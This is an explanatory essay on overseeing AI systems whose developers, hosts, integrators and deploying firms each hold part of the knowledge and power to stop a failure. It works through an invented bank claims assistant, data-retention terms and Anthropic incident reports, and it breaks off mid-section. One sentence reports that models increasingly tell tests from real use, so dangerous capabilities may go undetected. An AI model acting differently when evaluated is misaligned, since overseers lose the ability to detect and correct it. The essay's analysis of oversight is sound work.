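# AI oversight when the power to intervene and the knowledge to do so lie with different parties

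## The parties to an AI deployment and what oversight requires of them

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it threatens to cause harm. Governments increasingly rely on it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Commercial AI often involves several companies, rather than the one person and one machine that people usually picture. One company trains a model, a second runs it on its computers, a third builds a product around it, and a fourth uses that product to serve its own customers. The company that best understands how the model goes wrong may never see the settings where it does, and the people who see them may be unable to change the model.

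### One claims assistant, six parties

A bank might use an AI assistant to handle customers' claims that a card payment was fraudulent. A developer trained the underlying model for general use and can change it. A host, here a cloud company, runs the model on its computers. An integrator, a software firm much smaller than either, built the assistant by writing the model's standing instructions and connecting it to payment records and the refund system, and sells it to banks. The bank, as deployer, decides which claims the assistant handles, what customer data it may read and how large a refund it may issue without a signature. The users are the bank's claims handlers, who open cases and read the assistant's output. The assistant's work also affects outsiders who never use it, such as a shopkeeper who loses the payment for a television when the bank reverses it.

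A single claim passes through most of these parties within seconds. When a handler opens a case, the integrator's software combines the instructions, the customer's letter and the payment history into one request. It sends this through an API (application programming interface), which lets software use a model running on someone else's computers. The model replies with either text for the handler or a request to use a tool to look up an earlier payment, issue a refund or write to the customer. If the model requests a tool, the integrator's software uses it with the permissions the bank has granted and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step.

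An AI system that pursues a task this way, over many steps and by calling tools, is an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how independently it decides what to do). In the claims example, the integrator and the bank set both. An assistant that may refund £50 and one that may refund £50,000 can run on the same model, and the developer's tests of that model give the same results for both.

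The integrator could instead pick an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states in its definitions that downstream users can run and modify such a model without restriction. But the developer then has no role in daily operation. It sees no requests and cannot recall a faulty version.

Names for these roles vary. EU law calls the developer of a model its provider, while Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the bank. One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used over 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations and the links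 between them. They found a network rather than a chain, because a company can supply another in one relationship and buy from it in another. Their map is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals, so it probably misses many contracts like those between a small software firm and a bank.

### Four conditions, stated for one person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* they identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

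The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and pass the problem on to the provider. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option" and does not count, but an effective option counts even if it is unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

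Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The overseer may be unsure or ignorant about much else. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, hence their slogan that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires.

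*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to the point about pseudo-options. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, using support software that left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. People left with one action made better choices, because the software removed only unsafe actions. But they felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did, and they did not hold the developer more responsible. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the study measured felt rather than actual responsibility. Still, a claims handler whose screen offers only "approve" is in much the same position as the participants left with one action.

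### When no single party meets all four

The definition covers an "oversight person", a single human being. It allows two people to share responsibility only in the sense that each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to the same risk. Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility for simplicity and say the definition could be adapted to include it.

The definition needs that adaptation to fit the claims assistant. Suppose the developer knows from testing that the model tends to stop applying limits it received at the start of very long cases, but doesn't know that a bank relies on such a limit for refunds. The bank's handlers see some large refunds go out and have the authority to stop them, but believe they are sound decisions. On a strict reading of the definition, there is no effective overseer and nobody is morally responsible for the refunds, even though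 the developer and the bank together have everything oversight requires. Reed and colleagues report a similar argument from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that coherent accountability requires one entity to have knowledge and control at the same time.

To stop a refund, the party with the power to act must also know that it should. It is not enough for one party to know and another to have the power, so the parties cannot be treated as one large overseer. When knowledge and power are split, either the knowledge has to reach the party with the power, in time and in a form it can use, or the power has to go to the party with the knowledge.

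*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the first of these routes in its account of oversight, which can span several organisations. It distinguishes a real-time layer, where people correct or halt single outputs, from a systemic layer, where people retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where people enforce rules and contracts. An overseer who cannot deal with a risk in one layer can flag it to another. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on a scan, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) also counts stopping the system and calling in its developers among an overseer's possible interventions. The hospital is better placed than the bank, though, because it can see that the readings are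 wrong and can protect its patients before the vendor replies. The bank sees refunds that look normal, and the information that would make them look suspicious is in the developer's test results.

Self-control and fitting intentions also have organisational versions. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that managers must specify who may start which kind of intervention and under what conditions, but that permission is not enough, because employees also need to know that supervisors will recognise their interventions. On intentions, Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, such as that of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring tool for unfairness. A company that earns money on every request to a model it ought to withdraw has a similar conflict. These problems can arise within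 a single firm. The division between firms mostly adds problems of knowledge and power, each of which has two parts.

### Two kinds of knowledge and two kinds of action

Knowledge of the model covers its training, its test results and its failure modes, which are the recurring ways it goes wrong and the conditions that trigger them. Knowledge of the deployment covers the task, data, permissions, users and consequences. To recognise the refund problem, someone has to know both that long cases weaken limits and that this bank has long cases and depends on a limit.

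Reed and colleagues describe the same split. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle customise the models but are often smaller and less technically capable. The bank best understands its own use and the consequences of a failure, but may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the supply chain.

*Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on technology policy, describes information gaps for both deployers and developers. An employer who relies on a hiring tool may need to know whether the people in its training data resemble the employer's own applicants. The report adds, "The information asymmetry runs the other way as well." Developers may lack information about where their systems run, and so make inaccurate claims about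 them or fail to pass on limitations. For example, the developer of an image generator could not address deepfakes at scale without hearing about later adaptations and harmful incidents. People affected by an AI system may not even know that it is in use, which is quite possibly the shopkeeper's position. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report refinements and actual impacts back.

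NTIA drew on public comments and offered no measurements. Some figures for the downstream half now come from the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that the firms consider most important, only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. The numbers are rough because they are self-reported by about 100 firms, but they suggest that the bank in the example is ordinary. What a developer can learn about its customers' deployments depends largely on how much customer traffic it may keep.

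Causal power divides along the same line. The developer can change the model by retraining it, adding a filter that blocks certain requests or replies, rolling it back to an earlier version or withdrawing it. Such a change can reach every customer of that model, which makes it powerful but also risky, since a filter that prevents bad refunds at one bank may disrupt legitimate work elsewhere. Other actions change the deployment, such as revoking a permission, halting a task, restoring data or warning the people affected. These are local and usually quicker, and only they can deal with harm already done, since a new version of the model does not return the shopkeeper's money. But when one bank revokes the refund permission, the fault remains in the model that other banks use.

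Different actions call for different knowledge. The bank can halt everything on a bare suspicion, but a narrower remedy, such as splitting long cases into short ones, requires the developer's finding. The developer can start retraining on its test results alone, but cannot judge how urgent the matter is without knowing that money moves when the model slips. Where the model runs behind an API, the parties normally hold the following:

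| Party | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the deployment | Actions on the model | Actions on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most of what anyone has: training, tests, failure modes | What customers report and what their traffic shows | Retrain, filter, roll back, withdraw | Few, beyond cutting off access to the model |
| Host | Mainly what the developer publishes | Traffic volumes and technical faults, seldom the purpose | Stop serving a version; sometimes add a filter | Cut off the service |
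| Integrator | The developer's documents plus its own tests | Instructions, tools and product design; some of the live use | None directly, but can switch to another model | Change instructions, remove tools, halt tasks |
| Deployer | What its suppliers pass on | The most: task, data, permissions, users, consequences | None; can ask for a change | Revoke permissions, halt tasks, restore data, warn people |
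| User | Experience of its answers | The case at hand | None | Override a result, raise an alarm |
| Affected outsider | Usually none | The harm itself, perhaps not its cause | None | Complain or contest the result |

Contracts and technical choices change these entries. A bank that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, becomes partly a developer, as NTIA observes. Anyone who downloads open weights can alter the model, but does not gain the original developer's experience of how it fails. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software around an open model can remain a black box, and that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

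### Divided knowledge and knowledge that nobody has

Divided knowledge is a different problem from the better-known complaint that nobody fully understands AI. Developers cannot reliably say why a large model gave a particular answer, and as Reed and colleagues note, a model asked to explain its answer will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. All the parties lack this knowledge, and getting it will take research. When knowledge is divided, one party already has the missing fact in its files. The developer can know that long cases weaken limits without knowing why, and the bank could use that warning without an explanation.

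The distinction between the two is not perfectly clear. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may be unaware of a risk in its own system. A supplier may know of the risk and withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may have created the risk without noticing. The risk may also arise only from how different suppliers' components interact, and appear once the system is in use. Sharing existing knowledge solves the first problem but does little for the second.

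Neumann and Singh illustrate the third with an imagined workplace support chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classes the result as a mental health crisis, an open-weight model writes a response based on that classification, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report on file. No supplier could have warned of that sequence, because none had seen it. Someone would have had to follow a request through all the components to find it, and in most deployments no single party can see them all.

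## How divided knowledge leads both parties to leave a failure alone

A developer and a deployer can each have half of the information needed to recognise a failure. Each can assess its own half sensibly and decide to do nothing, without being careless or dishonest.

### An invented example

Suppose the developer of the model behind the bank's claims assistant has tested it on case files of every length. (The example is invented, with figures picked for easy arithmetic.) In very long files, condition C, the model gets 4% of refund decisions wrong. In all other files it gets 0.01% wrong. The developer believes that C holds in 1% of the model's use, so it computes an average error rate of

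0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%

It would recall the model if the average passed 0.1%. At half that level it sees no reason to.

The bank gives the assistant only its most complicated disputes, about 1,000 a day, and every one has a very long file. The developer's documents state only the average error rate, so the bank expects one wrong refund every two days. The assistant actually makes 40 a day. The bank would stop using the assistant at an error rate of 1%, or ten wrong refunds a day, but it continues because it believes the rate is a twentieth of that.

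A single message from either party to the other would change a decision. If the developer tells the bank that the model errs in 4% of very long files, the bank recognises that this describes its own work and stops using the model. If the bank tells the developer that all its files are very long, the developer has to recalculate the average error rate. If the bank accounts for 2% of the model's use and the developer's estimate holds for everyone else, C covers about 3% of use, the average rises to about 0.13%, and the developer recalls the model.

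The bank's message has this effect only because the bank accounts for a fairly large share of the model's use. If that share were below about 1.3%, the average would stay under 0.1% even if the bank reported everything it knew. The developer could still write back with a warning, but a recall rule based on an average gives small deployers little protection.

Each message is a single sentence, but sending either one would take up a lot of time. The developer doesn't know which customers have long files, so it has to warn them all. If it has 5,000 customers and each spends an hour checking whether the warning applies, the total is 5,000 hours, and if the developer sent dozens of such warnings, customers would soon stop reading them. The bank knows whom to write to but doesn't know that file length matters. It would have to describe its whole use of the assistant, which might take 20 hours,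 and the developer would need the same from every customer. A question would take far less time. If the developer asks all its customers whether their files exceed a certain length, and each takes a minute to answer, the total is about 83 hours.

All this assumes that the developer has found the 4%. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If the developer's tests missed C, it cannot warn the bank, which can then find the fault only by checking its own results.

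### Where the time goes

The time between the start of a fault and its remedy has four parts: detection (noticing that something is wrong), attribution (finding the cause), hand-over (getting the matter to someone who can act) and action.

Even a company that is both developer and integrator can be slow to find and fix a failure. Anthropic develops the Claude models and builds Claude Code, a programming agent, on top of them. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its products worse in March and April 2026. One of them introduced a bug on 26 March. Once a user had left a session idle for over an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn instead of only once, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic needed more than a week to discover and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Code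 reviews and automated tests had missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The three changes also affected different users on different dates, so the complaints together looked like a vague general decline.

An earlier episode was similar. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and another from 26 August to 5 September. The company ran its models on three hardware platforms, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems at first looked like normal variation. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not reported. Even within one company, the engineers who could change the system could not freely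 look at its failures. Passing a problem between teams also takes time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, expresses hope for tools that get each incident to the right team "with fewer hops".

The bank example can show what separate companies add. If the bank's staff fully recheck ten of the assistant's decisions a day, after five days they will on average have found two errors in 50 files. If the true error rate were 0.05%, the chance of finding two or more would be about 1 in 3,300, so the bank has good reason to think something is wrong. The other figures in this table are invented, but the first column adds up to the 15 days that the Claude Code bug lasted.

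| Stage | One company | Separate companies | Source of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 days | 5 days | None, if the bank keeps checking |
| Attribution | 8 days | 12 days | The bank removes customer data from its examples before the developer can study them |
| Hand-over | 1 day | 9 days | Three days each from bank to integrator, integrator to host, and host to developer |
| Action | 1 day | 4 days | The integrator tests the corrected model before switching to it |
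| Total | 15 days | 30 days | |
| Wrong refunds, at 40 a day | 600 | 1,200 | |

More than half of the extra delay occurs during the hand-over. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, make the same point without figures: when one organisation controls all the components, its teams can deal with a faulty update internally and avoid communication barriers between organisations. They also show that explanations of a model's output become less faithful as the supply chain grows longer. A complaint that passes through an integrator and a host may well lose detail in a similar way, which would make attribution slower too.

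The bank can, however, halt the assistant before the repair is ready. If it does so as soon as it detects the problem, on day five, it makes 200 wrong refunds instead of 1,200. If the developer warns the bank at the start, and the bank takes two days to confirm that its files are long before halting the assistant, it makes 80.

The zero in the table's detection row is also optimistic. A bank that trusts the 0.05% average would expect ten checks a day to find one error every 200 days. A manager could reasonably stop the checks as a waste of staff time, and the bank might then never detect the fault. Smaller deployers might see one odd refund each and notice a pattern only if somebody pooled their reports.

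### Dispersed knowledge, teams and many hands

Economists studied the problem of scattered knowledge long before AI companies faced it. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning. It grants that well-chosen experts might be the best holders of scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers have room for more cargo. This knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because whoever compiles a statistic lumps together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision, as the 0.05% average does with the bank's files.

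Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who then needs some information about the wider world. Prices can provide it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a source of supply has disappeared or someone has found a new use for tin. A warning about long files would likewise let the bank act without knowing the cause of the problem. But a request to the model costs no more when the model is more likely to get it wrong, so somebody has to decide to send the warning.

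Team theory studies which messages are worth sending. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), each member *i* has a strategy β<sub>i</sub>, a set of rules for what to observe, what to tell the others and what to do. A single payoff function ω(β, s) gives the team's result when its members follow the joint strategy β and the world is in state s. The team looks for the β that maximises the expected value of ω. A message belongs in that strategy if it improves the members' decisions enough to outweigh the resources used to send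 it.

If a wrong refund costs £50, the bank's limit of 1%, or ten wrong refunds a day, implies that the assistant saves it £500 a day in other ways. At 40 wrong refunds a day, the bank makes a net loss of £1,500 a day. At £40 an hour, warning all 5,000 customers costs £200,000, which would take 133 days to recover if this bank were the only one affected. Asking the question about file length costs about £3,300, which is recovered in just over two days, so the developer would ask it if the developer and the bank were a team.

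It could then reply with an instruction, such as to split any file above a certain length. *A Role for Instructions*, which extends the theory, points out that instructions don't require the mutual understanding between sender and receiver that other communication does, so they suit a developer and a bank with little shared vocabulary. But people don't easily find the best arrangement. In the experiment behind *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few did any calculation, and only 10% recommended the optimal system.

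Team theory, by definition, excludes conflicts of interest. Groves allows for them. In a company made up of semi-independent units, head office bases its decisions partly on reports from the units' managers, and a manager may gain by sending a false report. Paying every manager a salary plus a share of the whole company's profit removes that incentive, although it also rewards those who decide badly. Groves's solutions require a head who sets everyone's pay, and the developer and the bank have no such head.

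Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies this to disasters such as oil spills and bank failures. The people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though they usually should have. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be at fault without foreseeing the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the developer in the example has a poor excuse, because it knew that its error rate varied 400-fold between conditions and published a single average. The bank has a better excuse, although it never asked what the average covered.

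Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to watch for flaws in an organisation's structure and holding them responsible for any they miss. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but these conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from close ties with colleagues. The theory explains why nobody may feel responsible for the refunds, but it is less helpful for deciding who should receive which facts. Also, an overseer appointed by the developer would have no authority at the bank.

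### Why companies withhold what they know

*Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) divides the causes of organisational failure into incentive problems, where people do not want to act in the organisation's interest, and problems of limited knowledge and attention, where they do not know how to. Companies that depend on one another can fail for the same reasons, and a developer and a bank both have motives to stay silent.

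Some of these concern secrecy. The 4% figure may reveal how the developer tests its models and where they are weak. Rivals would like to know this, and so would fraudsters, who could pad their claims with paperwork until the model stops applying its limits. The bank's evidence consists of customers' letters and payment histories, which it must keep confidential. It could send just the file lengths, but only if it knew that length mattered.

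Liability gives both the developer and the bank a reason to avoid creating records. A warning proves that the developer knew of the fault by a certain date, and a report of 40 wrong refunds a day is an admission by the bank. Garicano and Rayo model a related habit, in which a subordinate hides useful but compromising information to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it. They mention the 2014 controversy over torture in the United States, in which the President appears to have been deliberately kept ignorant of details. Similarly, a developer's lawyers might prefer that nobody ask customers how long their files are.

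The developer may also fear that if it announces the fault, some customers will move to a competitor that has kept quiet about the same weakness in its own model. These motives are inferences from the companies' positions, and they do not show how often AI companies stay silent.

Two companies may both keep quiet even when both would gain from sharing what they know. Suppose that each disclosure costs the company that makes it £20,000 in legal review and commercial risk, and is worth £50,000 to the other. If both disclose, each gains £30,000. But each saves £20,000 by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so neither discloses and both gain nothing. A long business relationship can help, because a company that keeps quiet today may find that its partner withholds information next time.

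Economists usually analyse such conflicts as principal-agent problems, in which one party delegates work to another that may know more and want something different. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory to AI agents and doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Those remedies are more promising between a developer and a bank, because both respond to money and contracts.

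When a company does not share what it knows about a failure, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it lacks a motive or a channel for doing so. A useful test is whether the company would send the information if doing so were free and had no consequences. Anthropic's trouble in 2025 was largely the lack of a channel, since its engineers were looking for the faulty conversations but its privacy controls restricted their access. In 2026 Anthropic said that users had made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples online.

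An incident form would not help in the same way at a bank whose lawyers treat every entry as an admission of fault. That bank's incentives have to change, perhaps by protecting companies that report or by making them liable if they don't. But a duty to report does little for a bank that wants to help and doesn't know that file length matters. It can send the developer everything or nothing, and it will probably send nothing until somebody asks about long files.

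## What a developer can see of its customers' use

Every request to a model behind an API carries some information about the customer's work, so a developer that wants to know about long files may not have to ask. How much of this information the developer receives, and how long it may keep it, depends on the contract and on whose computers run the model.

### One request, there and back

Suppose first that the developer runs the model itself. The integrator's request about a new claim reaches the developer's servers with a key that identifies the integrator's account. The servers check the key and measure the text for billing. They may also run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and possibly dangerous. The model then writes a reply, here a request to refund £400, and the servers send it back. The developer can now record the prompt, the reply, the account,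 the time, the length of both texts and any classifier result.

The refund happens outside the developer's systems, though the assistant's next request may include a line confirming that it went through. The developer still doesn't learn whether a handler read the case before approving the refund, or whether the shopkeeper complained six weeks later. It may not even know which bank is involved, since an integrator can send requests from thirty banks through one account.

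According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), after a model's release its hosts know which companies use it, the companies that build applications know how people use those applications, and users and affected people experience the results. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that hosts also receive usage data, but that their customers often expect them to keep it private.

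Length is an exception, because the developer can measure it without reading any content. OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customers' content, and its zero data retention (ZDR) option removes only the content. A developer that had found the fault with long files could search its billing records and warn only the accounts that send long requests. It would not know what those requests were about, but it would have far fewer than 5,000 customers to write to. In the claims example, though, a cloud company hosts the model and has the detailed records, so the developer would have to ask for them.

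### What each access route leaves behind

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, which may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the law or the enforcement of its usage policy requires keeping them longer. If a shopkeeper's complaint arrives six weeks after the request, it will usually be too late for either company to look the request up.

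Some features leave a longer record. OpenAI's interfaces for stored conversations and for agents keep working data until the customer deletes it, and neither qualifies for zero data retention (ZDR). An integrator that tracks a case on OpenAI's servers therefore leaves more data with OpenAI than one that tracks it on its own computers.

Customers need the developer's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and developers still keep some data under it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, for human review. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Another OpenAI option combines automated safety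 checks with storage that the customer controls.

Anthropic went further in June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers those models. Claude Fable 5 has more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, but the rule covers it because the two share an underlying model. Anthropic's employees can read a conversation only if the company's systems flag potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

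When a cloud company serves the model, the bank needs to know which product it has bought, because that determines who handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes two versions of Claude on Google Cloud, one where Anthropic handles the data and one where Google does. Anthropic also handles the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon handles it for Claude on Bedrock. Where Amazon or Google handles the data, that company's terms apply, and even the text covered by Anthropic's 30-day rule stays in the cloud environment.

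A developer may also install a closed model on a customer's own machines, including those on a government's classified network. If the network has no outside connection, the developer sees none of the requests. It learns of a failure only if someone who is allowed to describe it does so, and secrecy rules may stop that person from explaining what the model was doing at the time.

The table gives terms from 2026, except for the consumer row. That row combines Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in October 2025, with the clause on deleted chats quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

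| Access route | Contents of the record | Time kept | Possible readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app (Claude) | Chats and coding sessions | Up to 5 years if the user allows training on them; deleted chats go within 30 days | Staff, within privacy limits that are stricter for chats users have not reported |
| API with standard logs | Prompts, replies, classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and enforcement | The developer's automated checks, and staff who enforce its rules |
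| API with ZDR | Normally no text; Anthropic keeps classifier results and OpenAI keeps suspected abuse images | No text after processing, but 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models | Normally nobody; reviewers in the exceptional cases |
| Model served by a cloud company | As for the API if the developer handles the data; otherwise as the cloud company's terms provide | The same, with 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models | The developer's or the cloud company's staff, depending on the product |
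| Closed model on a customer-run or classified system | Whatever the customer logs | As long as the customer decides | People the customer authorises |
| Open weights | Whatever the operator logs | As long as the operator decides | The operator and perhaps its host, but not the developer |

### Open-weight models in American companies

The last row of the table covers much commercial use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report mainly concerns national security and dependence on China, but its first finding is that these models are already in wide use and that much of that use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where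 it came from.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports on the three companies the chairs examined. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, defining that as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs. It said replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models almost at once for most other uses. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

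If Alibaba found a serious failure mode in Qwen, it could publish a notice, but it would have no contract with Airbnb and would see no traffic showing that Airbnb relied on the model to handle travellers' complaints. The third company, Anysphere, built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Before that, a Cursor customer who read a warning from Moonshot would have had no reason to act on it.

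It is uncertain how common such cases are. The three companies, which the chairs call illustrative, are too few to represent the American economy. The report also says that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) traces that figure to the repository Hugging Face. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people while another downloads it a hundred times for tests. The same article gives a better indication of use, reporting that open models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web applications, in June 2026. That figure covers only one platform's customers and includes open models from every country. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' finding that companies choose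 Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because they work well.

A company that runs an open model on rented cloud servers still has a host, as Stein and colleagues point out, and that host may be able to monitor the traffic. When companies and individuals run models on their own hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect usage data at scale.

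### Patterns that no single request reveals

A developer that receives every request can still miss a problem if it checks them one at a time. Individual checks work when a single request is plainly dangerous or a single reply is plainly wrong. Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule by saying that classifiers can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests.

A weak warning sign can become strong evidence when a developer can see many requests from the same account. Suppose the sign appears in 1% of ordinary requests and in 3% of requests from accounts that are causing harm, and that one account in 1,000 is harmful. A single request with the sign has only about a 0.3% chance of coming from a harmful account. Now suppose the developer can look at 1,000 requests from one account and finds the sign in 30 of them, when an ordinary account would produce about ten. If the requests are independent,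 the chance that this account is harmful is about 99.8%.

The calculation works only if somebody can examine the requests together. If ten hosts each receive 100 of them and do not compare records, each will typically find three signs where it would expect one. The chance that it is dealing with a harmful account then stays below 0.4% for each host, so none has enough of the evidence to act. A developer with a single integrator's account has the opposite problem, because it receives thirty banks' requests together and may not notice a problem at one of them.

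Keeping classifier results without the text, as Anthropic does under ZDR, preserves some of this evidence. The developer can still count instances of a sign that its classifier already checked for. But if its staff think of a new sign after deleting the text, they cannot search for it. Longer storage would solve that problem but reduce other customers' privacy, since in the example the developer would keep the requests of 999 ordinary accounts in order to have those of one other account.

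### Summaries in place of conversations

Developers can learn about general patterns of use without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic published the best-known method, Clio, in December 2024, and its *Commercial Customers* help pages include an article on it. A model first notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system groups conversations with similar notes, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify a person. The system then discards groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the others into broader categories that staff can browse.

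The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, used Clio to match conversations with the tasks that make up different jobs. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* used automated classifiers to label messages so that the researchers did not have to read them. Urania, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, adds differential privacy to this kind of analysis, a mathematical guarantee that including or leaving out any single record barely changes the published result.

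A method of this kind, applied to the claims assistant, might produce a group titled "decide disputed card payments". That would be valuable to a developer that knew about the fault with long files but not that money depended on it. If the developer also had the system record the length of each file, it could see how often long files came up in disputed payments, and it would no longer have to guess that long files made up 1% of use.

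The fault would be much harder to discover this way, because a wrong refund looks like a correct one in the text, and the model that writes the summaries has only the text that misled the claims assistant. The rule against small groups, which protects a small bank's customers from exposure, also removes rare failures and so can hide the bank's problem. The summaries also cover only conversations that the developer has, which may exclude ZDR customers, some cloud customers and everyone who runs open weights. Companies with sensitive work have the most reason to choose those routes, so a summary of the remaining traffic could make a model's use look safer than it is.

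### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's difficulties in 2025 are a useful test of what a developer can notice under good conditions, because the company had trained the model, ran much of the service itself and could change nearly all of it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

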